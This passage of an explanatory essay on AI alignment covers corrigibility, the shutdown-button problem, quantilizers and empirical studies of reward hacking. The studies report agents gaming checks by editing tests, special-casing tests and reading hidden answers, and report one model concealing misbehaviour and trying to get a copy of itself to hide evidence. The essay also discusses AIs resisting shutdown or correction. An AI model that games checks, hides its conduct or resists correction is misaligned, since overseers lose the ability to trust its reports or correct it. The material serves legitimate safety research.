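They also have to decide how much weight to give the rules. In the example, if the AI becomes capable enough to succeed 90 percent of the time, the total is 3.6 even with the full aversion of 5. A larger C would prevent this, but an AI with an unlimited aversion to lying might hardly speak, since almost any statement has some small chance of counting as a lie. Carlsmith prefers a limited weight, high enough to keep the AI safe but low enough to leave it useful.

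He is fairly optimistic about writing the instructions themselves. His earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that the most worrying behaviour, such as sabotage or directly harming people, would plainly violate almost any reasonable set of instructions. That is probably true of the cases people have thought of, but a search for loopholes would concentrate on cases nobody has anticipated.

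Carlsmith worries more about the first dangerous case. Developers can test an AI in situations where it has no real chance of seizing power, but eventually it may meet one where it does, and its good behaviour has to carry over the first time. To make this step as small as possible, he wants developers to test an AI thoroughly at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more freedom, without making it more intelligent at the same time. He compares this to working with a digital copy of a human brain. It would be wise to get to know the copy well before trusting it with something important, and not to give it a mind-altering drug on the same day.

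Developers could also keep checking a random sample of the AI's real work and training it on the results. If the AI couldn't tell which cases they would check, the dangerous cases would look just like its training. This would help only if the people or systems doing the checking could recognise bad work.

### Why an AI might resist correction

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training produces a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. They think a superintelligent AI would use its power to create the world those drives favour, which would contain almost nothing that people value. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book barely covers the older idea of fragile values because current methods are too crude to get an AI's values that close to human ones. He expects an AI to get some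 human values roughly right in training, but to favour something very different from what its developers hoped for in situations that training didn't cover.

Carlsmith replies that strange drives imply strange behaviour in some situations, but not necessarily an attempt to seize power in the situations an AI actually meets. Yudkowsky and Soares had already addressed a similar point in the book's online supplement. They say today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but thinks developers might avoid it by taking small steps. At his talk, someone described a race in which AIs invent a completely new type of AI and developers have two months to put it in charge of research. He agreed that a new type of system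 would be a great reason for worry.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can train *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct an AI or shut it down. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a chapter of the online supplement, they imagine a pill that makes people want to commit murder. Anyone who now cares about preventing murders will refuse the pill, even though they would be glad of the change afterwards. An AI has the same reason to prevent people from changing its goals. An AI that is good at solving problems is also good at getting around obstacles, which may include its developers' safeguards. Training might teach it to accept correction in tests, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to learn a brittle proxy for corrigibility that fails when the AI becomes more powerful.

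*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the supplement's account of MIRI's attempts to solve a simple version of the corrigibility problem. In this version, a machine should follow instructions until someone presses a button, then shut down. Let U₁ measure how well it follows instructions and U₂ how well it shuts down. If the machine maximizes only U₁, it will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, because shutting down would prevent it from following more instructions.

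The obvious repair, having the AI maximize U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does, can give it an incentive to get the button pressed. If it expects to score 0.6 by working and 0.9 by shutting down, it gains by frightening people into pressing the button. A programmer could rescale the two scores so that both start at 0.9, but the incentive returns when the work goes badly and the expected U₁ falls to 0.7. MIRI held workshops on this puzzle with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution.

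Carlsmith thinks research of this kind has focused too much on agents that maximize one consistent function over time. An AI with a rule against interfering with the button would not need to prefer either outcome. This avoids the puzzle about scores, but loopholes remain. If the button is in an office, the AI might start locking the office at night to protect the equipment, which would keep everyone from reaching the button until morning without breaking the rule.

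Instruction-following has a version of the same problem. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* points out that an AI told to fetch coffee will fail if someone gives it a new instruction on the way, so it has a reason to prevent new instructions. Carlsmith would answer that a well-trained AI asks only whether its next action follows its instructions, including any standing instruction to accept new ones, and does not try to maximize how many instructions it carries out over its lifetime. The risk depends largely on whether training produces the attitude he describes or a determination to finish the current task.

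One reader of his essay objected that "corrigible" was originally meant to describe a system that doesn't want to get round its safeguards. The researcher Max Harms, whose proposal Robert Wilbin summarises, wants to achieve this by making deference to people an AI's only objective. The AI would have less reason to look for loopholes, because it would have no other aim for deference to interfere with. But it would be pursuing its own learned concept of deference directly, so that concept would have to withstand more optimization than a rule used as a filter.

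### Quantilizers

Developers could also make the AI stop short of the highest-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one method, the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, developed for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1 percent, the quantilizer behaves like an ordinary person on the best of a hundred days, as judged by the scorer.

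This limits the harm even if the scorer is wrong. Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of an action a, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. A quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction the probability γ(a)/q and every other action a probability of zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a),

where the sum is the expected harm from ordinary behaviour. If q is 1 percent, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level, however badly the scorer misjudges the options.

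In the earlier example, the scorer gave its highest ratings to ten worthless options out of a million, so a full search always ended in disaster. The table shows how a quantilizer would do if every option started out equally likely.

| Fraction (q) | Options it can pick from | Chance of a bad option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.95 |
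| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten bad options and 9,990 excellent ones, so the chance of a bad pick is 0.1 percent. That is exactly 100 times the ordinary level, so the bound can't be any tighter. The quantilizer loses almost no value, because the best option is worth 1 and the average in the top 1 percent is nearly as high.

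A quantilizer can lose much more when the best options are very rare. If one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 1 percent quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. A smaller q would improve the odds, but it would raise the limit on harm by the same factor. Taylor proved that no other method does better under the same limit. *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to the idea, says roughly that someone who knows only that the expected harm of ordinary behaviour is limited can't improve on a quantilizer.

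The same introduction describes best-of-n sampling as a simple and nearly equivalent method. Drawing 100 options and keeping the best makes no option more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, which is why a modest search did so little damage in the million-option example. A quantilizer also avoids the KL penalty's weakness with heavy-tailed scores, because it limits how much more likely any action can become.

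The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour behind it is. Suppose one person in a thousand with access to a bank's systems would steal from it, and theft scores highest because it brings in the most money. A 1 percent quantilizer that starts from these people's behaviour will steal 10 percent of the time. Some actions are also safe when a person takes them once but dangerous when a million copies of an AI take them together. And if an ordinary action has even a tiny chance of killing everyone, multiplying that chance by 100 may be unacceptable.

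Repeated choices can weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, each with an ordinary probability of 1 in 1,000. Ordinary behaviour leads to it once in 10^15 attempts. A 1 percent quantilizer that chooses each step separately could make each one 100 times as likely, and the disaster would then happen once in 100,000 attempts. If the AI chose among whole plans instead, the disaster would again be at most 100 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour, but the AI would need a reliable estimate of how likely people are to follow each long plan.

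A language model trained only to predict text is an obvious source of such estimates. However, it has learned from fraudsters as well as careful professionals, and its predictions may be poor in situations nobody has written about. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a 2026 discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

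Other researchers want to abandon scores. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents work on AIs that have no function for ranking outcomes. Critics of such mild optimization point out that modest goals can also lead to conflict. An AI that wanted only a few trillion paperclips, rather than as many as possible, might still decide that people were likely to interfere and that it should act against them first.

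### What the replies do for the commonsense update

A quantilizer's limit on harm does not depend on how well the AI has learned human values. It would hold even if the scorer ranked actions in alphabetical order, although the AI would then be useless. So if quantilizers turned out to be safe, that would not be evidence that machines had learned human values well. Their safety would make the commonsense update matter less, because developers could use a scorer that failed at the extremes. Developers would still need to predict ordinary human behaviour accurately, which is closer to what language models have already shown they can do.

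Carlsmith's AI would fail after the replacement, because a filter based on a bad concept of honesty lets through bad actions. His reply therefore restores part of the update. Current models apply concepts such as honesty sensibly in many cases, including some new ones, which is relevant evidence about a system that uses those concepts to reject actions. This evidence supports the claim that models have learned human concepts well enough to follow rules when they aren't searching hard for exceptions, but not Barnett's larger hope that a model's judgments could serve as the goal of a general-purpose maximizer.

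Turner's reply would do the most to restore the claim that values are no harder to use than common sense. If values can guide a powerful agent without becoming the target of its search, the agent mostly needs good judgment in familiar cases. But this requires an agent that has such values, and GPT-4's answers to ethical questions are mainly evidence of its ethical knowledge. Someone can explain a value well without holding it, as a son who cares only about his mother's verdict can explain what it means to work hard.

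## What trained AI agents do with intentions they understand

Developers now train language models to work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and checking the results. Much of this training rewards an agent for passing an automatic check, such as a set of tests on the code it writes. Some agents pass the check without doing the task it was supposed to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking* or specification gaming. For example, if a faulty test counts 7 as not prime, an agent asked for a program that recognises primes can pass by adding a line that makes an exception for 7.

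This looks like strong evidence for the objection to the commonsense update, but that depends on why the agent does it. There are three main explanations:

- **Misunderstanding.** The agent's concept of what the user wants fails in an unusual case, so the agent treats the exploit as a proper solution.
- **Disregard.** The concept is sound, but it doesn't govern what the agent does.
- **Rewarded exploits.** Similar exploits earned reward during training, so the agent learned to use them.

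Only an agent that misunderstands what users want would show that learned values break in extreme cases. An agent that understands what users want but disregards it raises a separate question, which is whether a system cares about the values it knows. Rewarded exploits are a Goodhart effect, but the proxy that failed is often a test program that a developer wrote rather than anything the model learned about people. These last two explanations can overlap, because rewarding exploits is one way to produce an agent that knows what users want and does something else.

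### Whether the agent knows

The simplest way to check whether a model misunderstood what the user wanted is to ask it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this in 2025 with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. In some tasks that depended on speed, o3 had tampered with the clock that timed its program. When METR asked it about such solutions, o3 disavowed them and could say they were not what the user wanted.

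That is evidence of disregard. But asking a model whether a solution was really wanted suggests that something is wrong with the solution, and the model might answer no to any such question. A fairer test would also ask about honest solutions. A model may also recognise a problem when asked about it but overlook it in the middle of a task, much as models that knew what a car wash was for still recommended walking there.

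What agents write while they work is therefore useful evidence too. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the agent must predict a number for each record, and many records come from the same source, such as a single device. The agent can learn a general rule that also works for new devices, or it can look up the average for each device it has already seen. The lookup does very well on the public test, which contains the same devices, and badly on a hidden test with new ones.

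Two language models acting as judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the runs that both judges classified this way, six of the seven agents nearly always showed they knew about the shortcut.

An agent can be aware of a shortcut without knowing that nobody wants it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of these runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 34.7 percent and submitted the result anyway. Claude's doubts are good evidence that it disregarded the intention behind the task, but DeepSeek may have misunderstood it. That would be a fairly reasonable mistake, because the basic instructions told agents that the goal was to get the best score, and a company that expects the same customers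 to return has good reason to use their history.

Prasad and colleagues told the judges to include solutions that had drifted into the shortcut through ordinary attempts to improve the score, so the 57.1 percent is also not a rate of deliberate cheating. In half the runs, however, the agents received a rule warning against overlaps between the training and test data, which lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Unclear instructions are a less convincing excuse in those runs, although an agent could still fail to see that the rule applied to its own method.

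### Tests that contradict the instructions

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question.

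Agents in the main experiments were told to follow the written instructions, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

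Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or returned an object that counted as equal to anything. An instruction not to edit a file is hard to misunderstand, so the edits are clear evidence that the agents disregarded it. Code that makes an exception for one test is more ambiguous, because an agent might take the test to be a correction to the instructions.

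Cheating rates varied with the wording of the prompt, which suggests that some of the cheating did come from confusion about what the user wanted. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent of the time under the strictest one. The loosest prompt asked agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so they had to guess which mattered more. But misunderstanding an unclear instruction is different from having a concept of goodness that fails in extreme cases.

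Clear wording helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of the conflicting ones under a looser prompt and 54 percent under a strict one. Zhong and colleagues did not have the companies' training records, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits.

### Cheating more when the task is harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found that exploits became more common when only the difficulty changed. This suggests that misunderstanding is not their main cause, because if it were, they should be most common where the user's intention is least clear. The researchers hid answers and exploitable bugs among files that agents could open while playing text games. A program detected the exploits, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion. Across 12 models and four kinds of exploit, agents cheated in an average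 of 17.2 percent of three-game series.

In a separate experiment with five models, the researchers made three puzzles progressively harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Having fewer guesses does not change what it means to solve a word puzzle, so the models probably did not cheat more because they understood the task less well. More plausibly, honest play succeeded less often, so the agents turned to something that worked.

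Some of this cheating may have been innocent. An agent that is stuck has more reason to look through the files, and the program counted opening the hidden answer as cheating even if the agent found it by accident. But exploration alone does not explain well why agents still cheated some of the time when the researchers explicitly forbade it. In series of ten Wordle games, agents that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

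### How common exploits are

METR usually reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

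| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Estimates of long time horizons depend on a small number of long tasks, so a few exploits on those tasks can change the result enormously. This range therefore doesn't show that the model cheated most of the time. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt at them must have involved cheating. That fits the pattern in the puzzles, where exploits were most common when honest success was hardest.

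METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It also reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had seen it try to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. An agent that mistook an exploit for a proper solution would have little reason to hide it, so the concealment suggests that the model disregarded what was intended. METR's results cannot show how much of the cheating came from exploits having been rewarded, and METR cautions that the wording of its tasks may have affected the rate.

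Other figures vary so much that no single rate describes current agents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR as finding cheating in 16 percent of successful runs on its hardest tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a case outside the test environment, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal its answers, and that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

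These counts have a bias that matters for the commonsense update. Researchers mostly count exploits that they, or the models that help them, can recognise. A capable agent can usually recognise the same exploits, so in most counted cases it will seem to understand the task. If an agent found a solution that fooled both itself and the researchers, they would record it as a legitimate success. The studies are therefore better at detecting agents that disregard an intention they understand than agents that misunderstand it in the way the objection predicts. BaitBench's hidden test partly avoids this problem, because a solution that fails on new data will score badly even if nobody can see what is wrong with it.

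### What training had rewarded

The best evidence about the effect of training comes from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs. The later model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check.

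They tested the models in eight settings, most of which did not involve programming. In one, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and it could raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, an agent had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The checking program checked only the format of the answers, so the agent could pass by inventing a summary for the empty file.

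The later models used such exploits more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Training a model to solve mathematics problems does not normally weaken its understanding of what a summary is, so these results suggest that the training caused the increase, rather than a weaker grasp of the task.

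Consistent with this, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. According to the survey, such rates depend on the tasks and the surrounding software, so the comparison cannot establish what caused the difference.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether training had rewarded exploits or taught a style of reasoning that happens to lead to them. Some of the earlier models were also too weak to get far enough in a task to cheat. Anthropic has given more direct evidence because it can inspect its own training. It attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of tailoring code to particular tests at least partly to training that rewarded it.

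A model can also know how to exploit a checker without doing so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to predict what a checker will accept from its use of that knowledge to cheat. Training models to follow instructions appeared to make them better at this prediction, while their safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

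Training has often produced good behaviour well beyond its examples. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such requests had been very rare in its training on human feedback. This result is easier to explain if the model had learned something general about doing what a user asks than if it had learned only to repeat whatever had earned a reward.

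Several simple measures also reduce reward hacking. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. In the task with the empty file, telling agents to skip anything they could not solve brought the rate down to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. Much of this cheating seems to have come from agents that had no approved way to give up.

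Restricting agents' access to tests can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored performance on ordinary tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

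It is much harder to show that a model's good behavior in one setting will carry over to another. Four models were tested on both BaitBench and Roth and colleagues' games. The table leaves out BaitBench runs in which the agent logged no experiments, because Kimi often did not attempt the task.

| Model | Took the BaitBench shortcut | Opened the hidden answer in a game | Exploited a bug in a game |
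|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 1.8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 7.2% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8% | 1.8% | 40% |

The columns count different things, so the higher BaitBench rates mean little. But the order of the models also changes. Gemini exploited bugs least often and took the BaitBench shortcut almost as often as Claude, while Kimi did the reverse. This may be partly because the models interpret cheating differently. Reading a hidden answer is plainly cheating, but many human players would happily use a bug in a game. If so, some of the results in the table reflect misunderstanding, or at least disagreement about the rules, though in everyday cases rather than extreme ones.

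It can be equally hard to tell whether one developer is making progress. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, and the two Claude models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested had the lowest rates in their study. These results suggested that Anthropic was training the problem away, but the later Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in BaitBench, where the exploits were in the data rather than the tests.

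Remedies for cheating do not always transfer to new settings. In a small trial before BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to keep a log of their experiments, and the cheating stopped in all three runs. BaitBench required a log from the start, so the researchers also had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. The cheating rate was 56.3 percent with these judgments and 55.6 percent without them.

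Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can appear to fix this while leaving misbehaviour that particular triggers set off, so the model behaves well in an ordinary test but badly when a trigger is present.

METR has a similar worry about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly that model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and OpenAI had not trained the model's written reasoning to look innocent. If a later model showed far fewer exploits, it might have learned either to do what people want or to avoid detection. METR says outsiders cannot tell which by testing a finished model before release, and would need much deeper access to the developer's systems.
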